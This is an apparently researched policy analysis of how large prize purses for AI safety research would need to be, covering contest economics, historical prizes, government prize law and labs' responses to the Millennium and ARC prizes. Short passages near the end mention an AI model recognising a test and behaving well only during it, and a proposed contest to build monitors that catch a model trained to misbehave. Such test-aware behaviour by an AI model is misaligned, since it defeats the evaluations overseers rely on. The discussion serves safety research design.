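| Winning is worth an extra $10M | $11.4M | $47M | $218M |

OpenAI may have had roughly $7 million of compute per researcher in 2025, if a third of its employees were researchers. A team that left the lab and wanted to keep working with that much compute would need a purse several times larger than in the basic case.

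The chance of winning matters most, and it is also what a team knows least about. If the chance is one in five, misjudging the compute bill by $1 million changes the break-even purse by $5 million. A team that thinks its chance is one in five when it is really one in twenty will value the purse at four times what it is worth.

Benefits that every entrant receives also reduce the purse needed more than benefits reserved for the winner. If taking part is worth $1 million to a team with a one-in-twenty chance of winning, the purse can be $20 million smaller. A $1 million benefit for the winner alone would reduce the purse by only $1 million. Paying every entrant in cash would save the sponsor nothing, since it would have to pay all twenty teams. But some benefits, such as useful data or a joint publication, cost a sponsor little.

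The purse needs to cover only the extra costs of entering. If the five researchers have already finished a suitable project at their lab and need a week to write it up for the judges, the extra cost is about $123,000 in pay. With a one-in-five chance of winning, a purse of $615,000 would be enough. A prize the size of Martian's could therefore attract frontier researchers without redirecting more than a week of their work.

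### How rivals change the calculation

The chance of winning depends on who else enters, and a larger purse attracts more teams. If n equally good teams enter and exactly one wins, each has a chance of 1/n. The break-even purse is then n(W + C), the combined cost of all the entries. The $57 million purse would cover the combined costs of five frontier teams at $11.4 million each, and the $228 million purse would cover those of twenty.

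Setting a standard so high that perhaps nobody wins does not lower the sponsor's average cost. If the chance that some team wins falls from 100% to 50%, each team's chance halves and the break-even purse doubles, but the sponsor pays it only half the time. If entrants are well informed and want only cash, a prize costs the sponsor as much on average as hiring every team. However, the sponsor does not have to choose the teams in advance, and it pays nothing if they all fail.

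In practice, teams also choose how much to spend. The standard model of this choice, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, works like a raffle in which each dollar spent buys one ticket, so a team's chance of winning is its share of everyone's spending. In the model, teams are identical and *risk-neutral*, meaning that they value a one-in-ten chance of $10 million as much as $1 million for certain.

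If one team spends x and its rivals together spend X, its expected profit is Px/(x + X) − x. Spending another dollar raises its expected winnings by PX/(x + X)², and the team keeps spending until that gain falls to one dollar. Since the teams are identical, X = (n − 1)x. Solving for x gives:

spending per team = (n − 1)P/n²

Multiplying by n gives total spending of (n − 1)P/n, which is always less than the purse. Each team's expected winnings are P/n, so after paying its costs it expects to gain P/n². For a $10 million purse, the model gives these results:

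| Teams | Spending per team | Total spending | Expected gain per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5M | $5M | $2.5M |
| 5 | $1.6M | $8M | $400,000 |
| 10 | $900,000 | $9M | $100,000 |
| 26 | $370,000 | $9.6M | $15,000 |

As more teams enter, total spending rises, but each team spends less and has less reason to enter. This matters most for teams with good alternatives. Suppose a lab expects its five researchers' ordinary work to be worth $1 million more than their pay and compute. The lab's expected gain from the contest, P/n², must then be at least $1 million to match that. This requires a purse of $25 million with five teams, $100 million with ten and $676 million with 26. Students with a free summer give up less by competing, so they would still enter contests too crowded for the lab.

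Rivals do not discourage effort in every model. Korpeoglu (2015) points out that with more entrants, the runner-up is likely to be better, so a team must work harder to win. An open contest can therefore be the organiser's best choice more often than earlier theory predicted.

The best large test is *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011), a study of TopCoder, a company that runs online programming competitions. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and a program scored their answers. TopCoder divided the entrants, often several hundred, into rooms of up to 20 and awarded any cash prizes by rank within each room. Some people signed up but did not appear, so rooms working on the same problem had different numbers of contestants, nearly always between 15 and 20. This variation created something close to a natural experiment.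 The study compared 9,661 results, each for one room on one problem, across 645 problems, and adjusted for contestants' past ratings.

Each additional contestant lowered a room's average score by about 4.6 points, from a typical average of 283. Going from 15 contestants to 20 would lower the average by about 23 points, or 8%. The effect was just as large in rounds without cash prizes, where contestants competed only for rank and reputation. That fits the break-even formula, in which a lower chance of winning reduces the value of B as well as P.

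Adding contestants did not significantly lower the best score in each room, because each one was also another chance of an unusually good answer. About half the problems belonged to a single field, such as geometry, and usually had a standard method of solution. On these, each extra contestant lowered the best score by 5.5 points. On problems that combined several fields, each extra contestant raised it by about 2.2 points. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but the evidence for the small rise itself is weaker.

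Boudreau and colleagues measured scores rather than effort, and their data covered only contestants who had shown up to compete. Concentrating less for 75 minutes is also very different from declining to give up a year's pay. Still, the results suggest that a sponsor looking for one good idea on a poorly understood problem, as in the ELK contest, should admit as many people as possible. A sponsor that wants expensive teams to commit should narrow the field early. DARPA did this when it cut 42 teams to seven, who then competed for $8.5 million in the final, an average of $1.2 million per team.

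### Contests whose entrants outspent the purse

Entrants have often spent far more than the models predict. From 1996 to 2004, the Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed spacecraft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Hoyt and Phills (2007) report in *X PRIZE Foundation* that the 26 teams spent a combined total of more than $100 million, over ten times the purse. The Tullock model predicts a total of $9.6 million for 26 teams.

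XPRIZE, the foundation that ran the contest, later held a larger one for removing carbon dioxide from the air and oceans, with a $100 million purse from the Musk Foundation. XPRIZE (2026) reports that the carbon removal contest helped bring about more than $300 million of research and development between 2021 and 2025.

Similar figures exist for many other prizes. Scientific American's *Are XPRIZEs the Future of Scientific Discovery and Exploration?* includes an estimate that the $25,000 Orteig Prize, which Charles Lindbergh won in 1927 by flying from New York to Paris, drew $400,000 of spending. In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) collected figures for spending that range from two to 50 times the purse. Their best guess for large prizes is two to ten times.

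These ratios of spending to purse are unreliable. Kudymowa and colleagues did not check the underlying numbers, and they suspect that researchers have studied successful prizes more than failed ones. Their list includes an estimate that spending on the Ansari prize was 40 times the purse, four times the usual figure. Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, calls such measures "fuzzy".

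High ratios of spending to purse are also partly deliberate. Kay reports that some experts recommend a purse of a quarter to a third of the expected cost of meeting the goal, so even a single team making a full attempt would have to spend three to four times the purse. For the five frontier researchers, that rule suggests a purse of $2.9 million to $3.8 million. With a one-in-five chance of winning, the larger purse would give them expected winnings of $760,000 and leave $10.6 million of their costs uncovered. A purse of that size works only if the team gains something besides cash that makes up the difference.

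### Why teams spend so much

Overconfidence is one possible reason teams together spend more than the purse. A risk-neutral team that wants only cash will spend up to its own estimate of its chance of winning, p, times the purse, P. For 26 teams to spend $100 million on a $10 million purse, their estimates of p would have to add up to ten, an average of 38% each, when only one of them could win. The Carbon Removal teams would need to have overestimated their winnings only threefold, which is plausible, especially since many teams had little idea who else was competing.

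Overconfidence cannot explain why the Ansari winner spent more than the prize, however. Kay reports that the aircraft company Scaled Composites spent about $30 million to win $10 million, so it would have lost about $20 million on the prize even if certain of winning. The company accounted for nearly a third of all the teams' spending. Only two other teams made any test flights, and no other team attempted to win.

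Commercial value explains more. After its success, Scaled Composites signed a $250 million contract to build spacecraft for Virgin Galactic, Richard Branson's space tourism company. An 8% profit on that contract would have covered the $20 million shortfall. If the company had thought it had only an even chance of winning, it would have needed to expect a 20% profit. The rules required room for two passengers as well as a pilot, which favoured designs that somebody might buy. Hoyt and Phills note that many of the losing teams also planned to go into commercial spaceflight.

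The further a contest's goal lies from market opportunities, the larger the prize must be, according to a study by the National Academy of Engineering. XPRIZE hoped that a large manufacturer would buy some of the technology from its contest for highly efficient cars, but none did, according to Scientific American. AI safety contests vary widely in how close their goals are to a market. A system that repairs software has obvious customers. A proof that some training method makes an AI report what it knows might be valuable to every frontier lab, but its inventor might find it hard to charge for the idea once the contest had made it public.

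Prestige also counts as part of B, and can attract money from people who do not expect any back. XPRIZE's *Mojave Aerospace Ventures Wins The Competition That Started It All* describes how Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, financed the team that won the Ansari XPRIZE. Kudymowa and colleagues quote the science policy expert Thomas Kalil, who argues that wealthy people will spend tens of millions of dollars to be associated with a historic achievement, but that most areas of science are unlikely to attract such interest. A better method of detecting backdoors may appeal less to a rich sponsor than a crewed rocket does.

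Finally, teams would have spent some of the money anyway. Kay reports that serious entrants generally have their own funding and goals beyond the contest. XPRIZE says only that the $300 million of carbon research "may not have occurred otherwise". If half of it would have happened anyway, the contest redirected $150 million, or $1.50 for each dollar of the purse. If two-thirds would have, the ratio falls to one to one, about what the simple models predict.

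The Carbon Removal contest may well have drawn new people into the field, since more than half of its 1,334 registered teams formed after the launch. But carbon removal was also attracting investors at the time. illuminem, a sustainability commentary site, mentions one venture fund raising $350 million for it around the time of the contest's first awards. Many entries were also slight, and only 287 of the first 1,133 were eligible to compete.

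Hours worked give a rough check on the $300 million. XPRIZE says the top 100 teams put in 5.8 million hours, equivalent to about seven full-time people per team for four years. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is $290 million before any spending on equipment, so the total is a credible measure of the work the teams did, but it doesn't show how much of that work they did because of the prize.

XPRIZE also credits the contest with a 33-fold return, on the grounds that participating companies raised $3.3 billion during and after it. The investors were buying shares in companies that expected to sell carbon credits, and Microsoft, Google and others were already customers. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what a purse can buy, particularly in a field without a comparable market.

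Gregg Maryniak of the X Prize Foundation told Kay that the Ansari organisers wanted a purse "not so large that the traditional aerospace industry players would be attracted". Frontier labs are the AI equivalent of those companies, so a sponsor that wants them to take part has to offer a purse large enough to attract them.

### Risk, savings and employers

The break-even formula is for people who care only about their average winnings, but most people are more cautious with their own money. This caution is often modeled by counting each doubling of a person's wealth as equally welcome. A loss then hurts more than an equal gain helps, by an amount that depends on the person's wealth.

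The two students each risk $35,000 for a one-in-ten chance of half the purse. If each has total wealth of $1 million, including future earnings they could borrow against, the break-even purse rises from $700,000 to about $830,000. If each can draw on only $100,000, it rises to about $9.5 million. Few students can borrow against a future salary to enter a contest, so for many of them the break-even purse is probably far above $700,000. This does not apply if entering costs them little, as when the work also counts towards a thesis.

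Frontier researchers are usually much richer, but most of them still couldn't pay a $5 million compute bill. They could find an investor to pay it in return for a share of the winnings. If the team had a one-in-five chance of winning, the investor would need $25 million from a win to break even on average, or $50 million to double the money. The researchers need another $32 million to replace their pay, so the purse would have to be $82 million if the investor wanted to double the money, compared with $57 million if the researchers could pay the compute bill themselves.

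Their employer may also have a claim to the winnings. Technology companies commonly require staff to sign over inventions related to their work, and many restrict outside jobs. California law, which covers much of the staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, lets employees keep inventions they make in their own time without company equipment, unless the inventions relate to the employer's business or planned research. A lab employee's AI safety work often would. Owning an invention doesn't necessarily entitle the employer to prize money, so the outcome would depend on the contract and the contest's rules. If the researchers could keep only half of the winnings, the break-even purse would double to $114 million.

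If the lab enters as a company, it keeps any purse it wins and continues to pay its researchers, who bear no risk. The lab can spread the risk over many projects, but it must cover the full value of what the researchers would otherwise have produced, which may be well above their pay.

### Paying in stages

A sponsor can reduce these problems by paying some of the money before the end. Delaney suggests awarding prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners share their findings, and combining prizes with grants. XPRIZE paid out $20 million of its carbon purse early, $5 million to student teams and $15 million for early demonstrations. DARPA went further in its 2007 Urban Challenge for self-driving vehicles. Kay reports that it set aside $12 million to support qualified teams, at up to $1 million each, and $3.5 million for the winners. The early money helped some of the best performers,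 particularly smaller teams, stay in the contest.

Early payments get money to teams sooner and shift some of the risk to the sponsor, but they do not by themselves make a contest cheaper. Suppose five frontier teams compete on equal terms, and each has a 50% chance of earning a $5 million milestone payment. Each team then expects $2.5 million from the milestone, so the final purse can fall from $57 million to $44.5 million. But the sponsor also expects to pay $12.5 million in milestones, which brings the expected total back to $57 million.

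Splitting a prize into stages saves money if it persuades weaker teams to stop. If the first quarter of the work costs each team $2.85 million, and half of the teams then learn that they cannot win and drop out, the average team spends about $7.1 million instead of $11.4 million. The combined cost for five teams falls from $57 million to about $36 million. The sponsor could then offer about $21 million less in total, as long as the first test identifies the right teams. The test might eliminate a project that starts slowly but would have succeeded.

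## How large a purse could a government offer?

US law sets no maximum for a federal prize. The U.S. Code's *Prize competitions* allows any agency to offer prizes that encourage innovation helpful to its mission, and its *Prizes for advanced technology achievements* gives the Defense Department separate authority. Both laws require an official's approval or notice to Congress for prizes above certain amounts, and the European Union has a similar rule.

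| Sponsor | Sum | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Any US agency | More than $1M awarded | The head of the agency must approve |
| Any US agency | Purse of more than $50M | The agency must notify two congressional committees and wait 30 days |
| US Defense Department | More than $2M in cash, or a prize worth more than $20M | An under secretary must approve |
| US Defense Department | Contract worth more than $20M, given as a prize | The department must notify Congress within 15 days of the award |
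| European Union | €1M or more | The Commission must first inform the European Parliament and the Council |

None of these sums is a ceiling, and the statute gives the two congressional committees no power to refuse. The Defense Department had a ceiling of $10 million per prize until 2021, when Congress let the under secretary approve more. In December 2025 Congress doubled the department's thresholds to their present level, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The $57 million purse that would let five frontier researchers with a one-in-five chance of winning break even would need only an official's approval and a month's notice.

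Finding the money is harder because, under the general authority, an agency cannot announce a prize until Congress has appropriated the whole purse or a donor has committed it in writing. The appropriated money then stays available until the agency spends it. So the practical limit is how much Congress will set aside for a prize that may never be awarded.

The general authority also restricts who can win. Companies must have their main place of business in the United States, and individuals must be citizens or permanent residents. A foreign researcher on a temporary visa at an American lab could not win alone, though the lab could enter as a company. The Defense Department's statute has no such rule. Under the general authority, the government gains no rights over a winner's invention without written consent, so paying a lab for a safety method would not automatically let its rivals use it.

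Most federal prizes have been small. In an early count, the Congressional Research Service found more than 840 contests since 2010, with over $280 million in prize money, an average of about $330,000 each. Agencies using the general prize authority offered just over $30 million in fiscal 2016, about as much as the AI Cyber Challenge later offered alone. Congress can offer more when it wants a particular result. In 2021, it provided $115 million for two prizes for capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

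Britain has no equivalent statute with fixed thresholds, but departments need the Treasury's consent for novel or contentious spending, which would include a very large prize. In 2008 the Scottish government offered £10 million for wave and tidal power and never found a winner. The Longitude Prize, backed by the British government, paid £8 million in 2024 for a rapid test to guide antibiotic use. The EU's largest cash prizes have been €10 million, including one that the German rocket company Isar Aerospace won in 2022.

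### Bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) would have the National Science Foundation run prizes for AI research. Each winner would receive at least $1 million, or at least $10 million in a required contest on cancer. The foundation could offer more than $50 million if it gave Congress the usual notice. AI safety and interpretability appear in the last of 16 categories, alongside privacy and bias, so the foundation could run the programme without offering a safety prize.

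The bill contains no money, so the foundation would have to ask other agencies, companies, charities and state governments for it. FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes* reports that an earlier version, introduced in 2024, failed to advance in either chamber. The sponsors tried again in February 2026, and PolicySoup's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) still listed the House bill as in committee that September. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

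### What governments spend on AI safety now

A large prize would be an abrupt change for the public bodies that work on AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute is the better funded of the two main ones. Britain's science department planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

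The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the standards agency NIST and has about $11 million a year. The 2027 budget request would raise this to $28 million (NIST, 2026). A House discussion draft would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

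The table converts these sums at the October 2026 exchange rate and compares them with Anthropic's compute spending of about $4.5 million an hour.

| Programme | Sum | Anthropic's compute |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, planned annual budget | £60M ($81M) | 18 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute, extra funding | £120M ($161M) | 36 hours |
| US center, current annual budget | $11M | 2.4 hours |
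| US center, 2027 request | $28M | 6 hours |
| Alignment Project, all funding | £27M ($36M) | 8 hours |

A $50 million purse would take more than four years of the US center's budget at its current level. The center could hardly offer one without new money, and a legislator might reasonably ask why that money should not fund the center's own tests of AI models.

The Alignment Project, a British-led grant programme, is the nearest public alternative to a prize. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, charities and companies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners have since brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, helped them improve their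 plans and budgets, and funded 60.

If the first round used all £27 million, the average grant was £450,000, though the true figure was probably lower because the institute planned a second round. Funding all 800 applicants at that average would have cost £360 million, or about $480 million. Many of the rejected proposals may have deserved rejection, but a sponsor with $1 billion would have to believe that a prize would do more good than funding all of them twice.

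### The case for billions

A purse in the billions could buy a lab's effort, not just a few people's time. Suppose Anthropic gave a tenth of its compute to a prize for a year. At its current rate of spending, that would cost about $4 billion. If Anthropic had a one-in-three chance of winning, the purse would have to be about $12 billion to cover that cost on average, before counting staff or lost sales.

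A large purse could still be a bargain. The United States produces about $30 trillion of goods and services a year. If a safety method reduced the probability of a catastrophe costing one year's output by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $30 billion on average. The government would also pay only if someone found the method.

Governments have made promises on this scale for medicines. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries if the vaccines met a set standard, an arrangement called an *advance market commitment*. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid vaccine, with payment due only after regulators had authorised the vaccine and the companies had delivered it. Both deals attracted large, profitable companies, and the sponsors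 knew what they would get for their money.

A prize paid only on success is less of a bargain if someone would have solved the problem anyway. Suppose researchers have a 40% chance of solving a problem without a prize, and a $10 billion purse raises this to 45%. The government can expect to pay $4.5 billion for an improvement of five percentage points, or $90 billion per extra solution. If the purse instead raises the chance from 5% to 10%, the expected payment falls to $1 billion and the cost per extra solution to $20 billion. Huge prizes are therefore best aimed at problems that labs have little reason to solve themselves, rather than at methods that would also make AI models more useful to customers.

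### A promise that must outlast a government

A team that spends five years working towards a prize has to trust legislators who have not yet been elected. Congress can take back money it has appropriated, as long as nobody has a legal claim to it. In 2004 it set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and treatments against biological and other attacks, so that companies would believe there would be a market for them. Later Congresses moved some of that money to other programmes.

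In December 2023, Congress ordered the Defense Department to set up a prize contest for detecting and watermarking AI-generated content. The law didn't set a prize amount, and the authority to run the contest expired two years later.

Even when the prize money remains available, the sponsor may change the terms. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison's timekeeper performed well enough on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62, but the judges demanded further trials and imposed new conditions. Harrison received the last large payment from Parliament in 1773, aged 80.

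A sponsor can reduce these risks with a binding contract or by handing the money to an independent trustee. For the pneumococcal vaccines, the donors signed legal agreements and the World Bank took on the risk that one of them would fail to pay. But such arrangements remove much of the political appeal of paying only on success. A US agency using the general prize authority would need the full $10 billion before it could announce the contest. That is more than five times NIST's annual budget, and other programmes could not use the money while the agency waited for a winner.

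### Defining the winning condition

The vaccine sponsors could specify the strains a vaccine had to cover and rely on regulators to test it. No such specification exists for aligned AI. A method might work on every model available to the judges and fail on a more capable one, particularly if that model could recognise the test and behave well during it. Paying billions for a method that later failed would waste the money and could lead labs to trust a system they should not.

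Delaney suggests a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment", paid only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with great confidence that someone has done so. But he doubts that one big prize at the end is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps.

Finding judges would be difficult too. Under the general US authority, a judge may not work for an entrant or have a financial interest in one. That excludes staff of any lab that enters, and former staff who still hold its shares. A panel without them would have fewer people who had worked on the most capable models.

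Prizes work better for narrower goals. Delaney thinks the most promising goal is hardware that verifies what AI chips are doing, because engineers can specify it in detail. One possibility is a device that lets a data centre run existing AI models but prevents it from training new ones. A government could promise to buy a set number of these devices at a set price, much as governments have done with vaccines. The Defense Department's statute already lets it award a purchase contract as a prize.

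Delaney also proposes a contest in *AI control*, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. Entrants would use a weak model to build a monitor that catches malicious actions by a stronger model, which the organisers would have trained to misbehave. The rules would set a minimum reliability and a maximum amount of compute. Judges could score entries automatically, but a monitor that catches a model trained to misbehave might miss one that became misaligned in some other way.

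### Public money for highly paid people

A legislator who voted for a frontier-sized purse would have to defend the winners' pay. The $57 million purse comes to $11.4 million for each of the five researchers, 58 times the 2025 limit on most federal salaries. If their lab entered instead, the money would go to a company with perhaps $17 billion in quarterly revenue. Voters could fairly ask why taxpayers should pay AI companies to make their own products safe, when governments usually expect factories to pay to clean up their own pollution.

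How large a purse a government could offer depends on who benefits from the work. A lab that makes its own model safer gains customers and avoids lawsuits, so it has reason to pay for much of that work itself. A method that every lab could use also benefits the public and the lab's rivals, so a prize for it is easier to justify, provided that winners must publish their methods.

Excluding frontier labs would avoid the objection. Delaney suggests something similar for annual awards, arguing that outside researchers will respond more to cash. Excluding the labs would also suit some supporters of the grand challenges bill. FedScoop reports that Senator Martin Heinrich presented the contests as a counter to private investment in tools that "automate away good-paying jobs". But a contest closed to the labs would not need a purse on the scale of their budgets, because its entrants would have much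 less to give up.

### Private purses

Philanthropists could offer more than governments have so far. In October 2025 the foundation that controls OpenAI announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI, about 300 times the UK AI Security Institute's planned annual budget. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion charge in a single quarter for matching staff donations, about 25 times that budget. Either sum could fund a purse far larger than DARPA's, though neither is a safety prize.

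Delaney suggests that AI company staff endow prizes, and jokes about a $1 billion "Amodei-Altman Alignment Award", named after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Some researchers are reluctant to take grants from such people because doing so might seem to compromise their independence. Delaney thinks clear criteria and outside judges would reduce this problem but not remove it. Donors would not need a vote in Congress and could admit entrants from any country.

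A commenter on Delaney's post proposed a $1 billion prize that would avoid defining success in advance. Each year, a jury would look back at up to ten earlier years and, for each one, award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well. Ten successive juries would judge each of ten years of work, making 100 awards over about two decades, with payments peaking at $100 million a year. Later juries could correct earlier ones as the effects of the work became clearer. But a researcher would be working for an award that might arrive ten years later, from a jury whose members are still unknown. As an incentive, that is probably worth much less than $10 million paid today.

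Private donors also bring risks. Much of the new wealth is in shares of AI companies, so a purse could shrink when the industry is in trouble, as the FTX Future Fund's did when FTX collapsed. Delaney advises placing the money with a reputable institution that is very unlikely to go bankrupt. Donors may also gain financially if judges declare a lab's method safe, which makes independent judging more important than in most contests.

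US agencies may accept private donations for a purse, so a philanthropist could give $1 billion and leave the rules and judging to the government. The law forbids agencies from giving donors special consideration in return, and the purse would fall under the general authority's nationality rule. For the arrangement to be worthwhile, the government would have to be a more trusted judge than anyone the philanthropist could hire.

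### Asking or requiring labs to do the work

Governments can also ask labs to pay for safety work themselves. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

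Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies later agreed on dates. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same day.

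This costs the government almost nothing and could redirect more effort than most prizes. If one lab added 50 new people to its safety team at Anthropic's average cost, it would spend $64 million a year, more than twice the AI Cyber Challenge's purse. However, the labs may count existing staff, and they set their own standards. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

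A binding law has more force. Under the EU's AI Act, the makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's recent revenue, the maximum would be about $2 billion a year, comparable to the purses Delaney imagines, and the government would collect the money instead of paying it.

Rules work best when regulators know what they want labs to do, such as testing a model before release or reporting an accident. Regulators cannot order a lab to discover a method nobody knows how to find, and their rules do not apply to the student or professor who might find it instead. A government could require labs to run known tests at their own expense and offer prizes for better tests.

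## Do frontier labs and their researchers change course for money?

In 2026 frontier labs solved two mathematical problems that each carried a $1 million prize, and reached near-perfect scores on the puzzles behind a $2 million contest. The prize money does not seem to have been the reason in any of these cases. Individual researchers have responded more visibly to money, but mostly to firm job offers at many times their current pay.

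### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven unsolved problems. Grigori Perelman solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003. When the institute offered him the money in 2010, he turned it down, partly because it had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he had built on. The other six stayed open until September 2026.

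That month OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they do. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can form a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

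OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's own account. OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they assigned groups of AI agents to every one still open and to some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents solved a problem related to Navier–Stokes, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model spent 17 more hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

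The company then gave up the money: "We do not intend to claim the Millennium Prize for this result."

OpenAI did not publish a cost. *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), Daily Baltic's summary of a commentary by Kristjan Port for the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, gives an estimate of at least $10 million for computing and electricity, but not the estimate's author or method.

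OpenAI's usage figures allow a rough check. The agents produced about 130 billion *output tokens* (the word fragments that language models write) while working on Navier–Stokes. For that many tokens, a $10 million bill would work out to $77 per million, which is close to what labs have charged customers for their most expensive models. Anthropic, for example, charged $75 per million for Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

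The chips may have cost OpenAI much less than $10 million. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, each on its own chip at $2 an hour, the bill would be about $1.8 million. If two agents shared each chip, it would be less than the prize. This estimate leaves out the cost of training the model and whatever OpenAI could have earned by using the chips for something else. The $10 million is therefore a plausible retail price, but OpenAI's actual cost is uncertain.

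OpenAI's refusal of the prize is better evidence than the cost estimate. However much the company spent, it did not want the $1 million, which would have covered about ten minutes of its planned compute spending in 2026.

### What drew the labs

OpenAI said the effort began with a rumour about rivals and a model that had suddenly become much better at mathematics. It said it published the result to report on its models' progress and to tell the world what to expect from the next ones. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a famous proof is good advertising. Companies seldom give commercial reasons for scientific announcements, so OpenAI's stated reasons are probably incomplete.

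The argument that followed was about credit. The rumour concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. They had solved a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI, believing that the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, offered them a joint announcement. It later recognised that they had been first to solve their own problem. OpenAI said that none of its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before publication, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute as a test of whether researchers can safely use labs' tools on unpublished discoveries.

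On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge proposed the initial strategy, and the work took about six weeks with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, six weeks of one person's time costs about $150,000, so the prize would have covered Alpöge's pay several times over. The computing probably cost more than Alpöge's time.

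Even the full prize would be tiny for Anthropic compared with the commercial value of the publicity. If the proof raised the company's revenue by 0.1% for one quarter, it would bring in an extra $17 million.

The institute has not decided whether to pay for either result. Its rules require a solution to appear in an approved academic publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and gain broad acceptance among mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. Even if a journal had published the Riemann proof the day it was announced, the institute could not pay before late 2028.

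A computer has checked the Riemann proof, so its correctness is not the obstacle. But Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, sets two tests: correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The second will take longer, since the proof runs to 17 million lines of code, or about 250,000 pages. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said that the rules dated from before AI and that "we haven't decided", a remark to the BBC that appears in Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

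The Clay Mathematics Institute says it offered the $1 million to show the public that mathematics still had important open problems, to emphasise the value of working on the hardest ones and to recognise historic achievements. It never meant the money to cover anyone's costs. The list may have influenced which problems the labs chose, even though the cash did not persuade them to start. OpenAI's agents worked on "all open Millennium Prize problems", and it is hard to know whether they would have attempted the same six without Clay's list.

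OpenAI might have claimed a $100 million prize, but the prize would not have redirected any effort, because the company did the work without one.

### The ARC Prize

A second contest shows what labs and outsiders each did with the same problem. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, consists of small games without instructions.

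The ARC Prize Foundation runs yearly contests on these puzzles. Under its 2026 rules, entrants must publish their methods under an open licence. Their programs run without internet access, so they can't use models such as GPT and Claude that work only through their makers' servers. The organisers also limit hardware and running time.

In 2025 the contest drew 1,455 teams. The winning team solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 each, according to ARC Prize (2025). The grand prize required 85%, so nobody won it, as in 2024. The foundation paid $50,000 for the top five scores and $87,500 for research papers.

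AI companies were already scoring higher outside the contest by spending more per puzzle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. The start-up Poetiq reached 54% at about $30 a puzzle with software that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers. All four leading US labs at the time (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI) published ARC scores when they released new models, so they wanted to do well on the benchmark, but they didn't pursue high scores in a way that would have won them the prize money.

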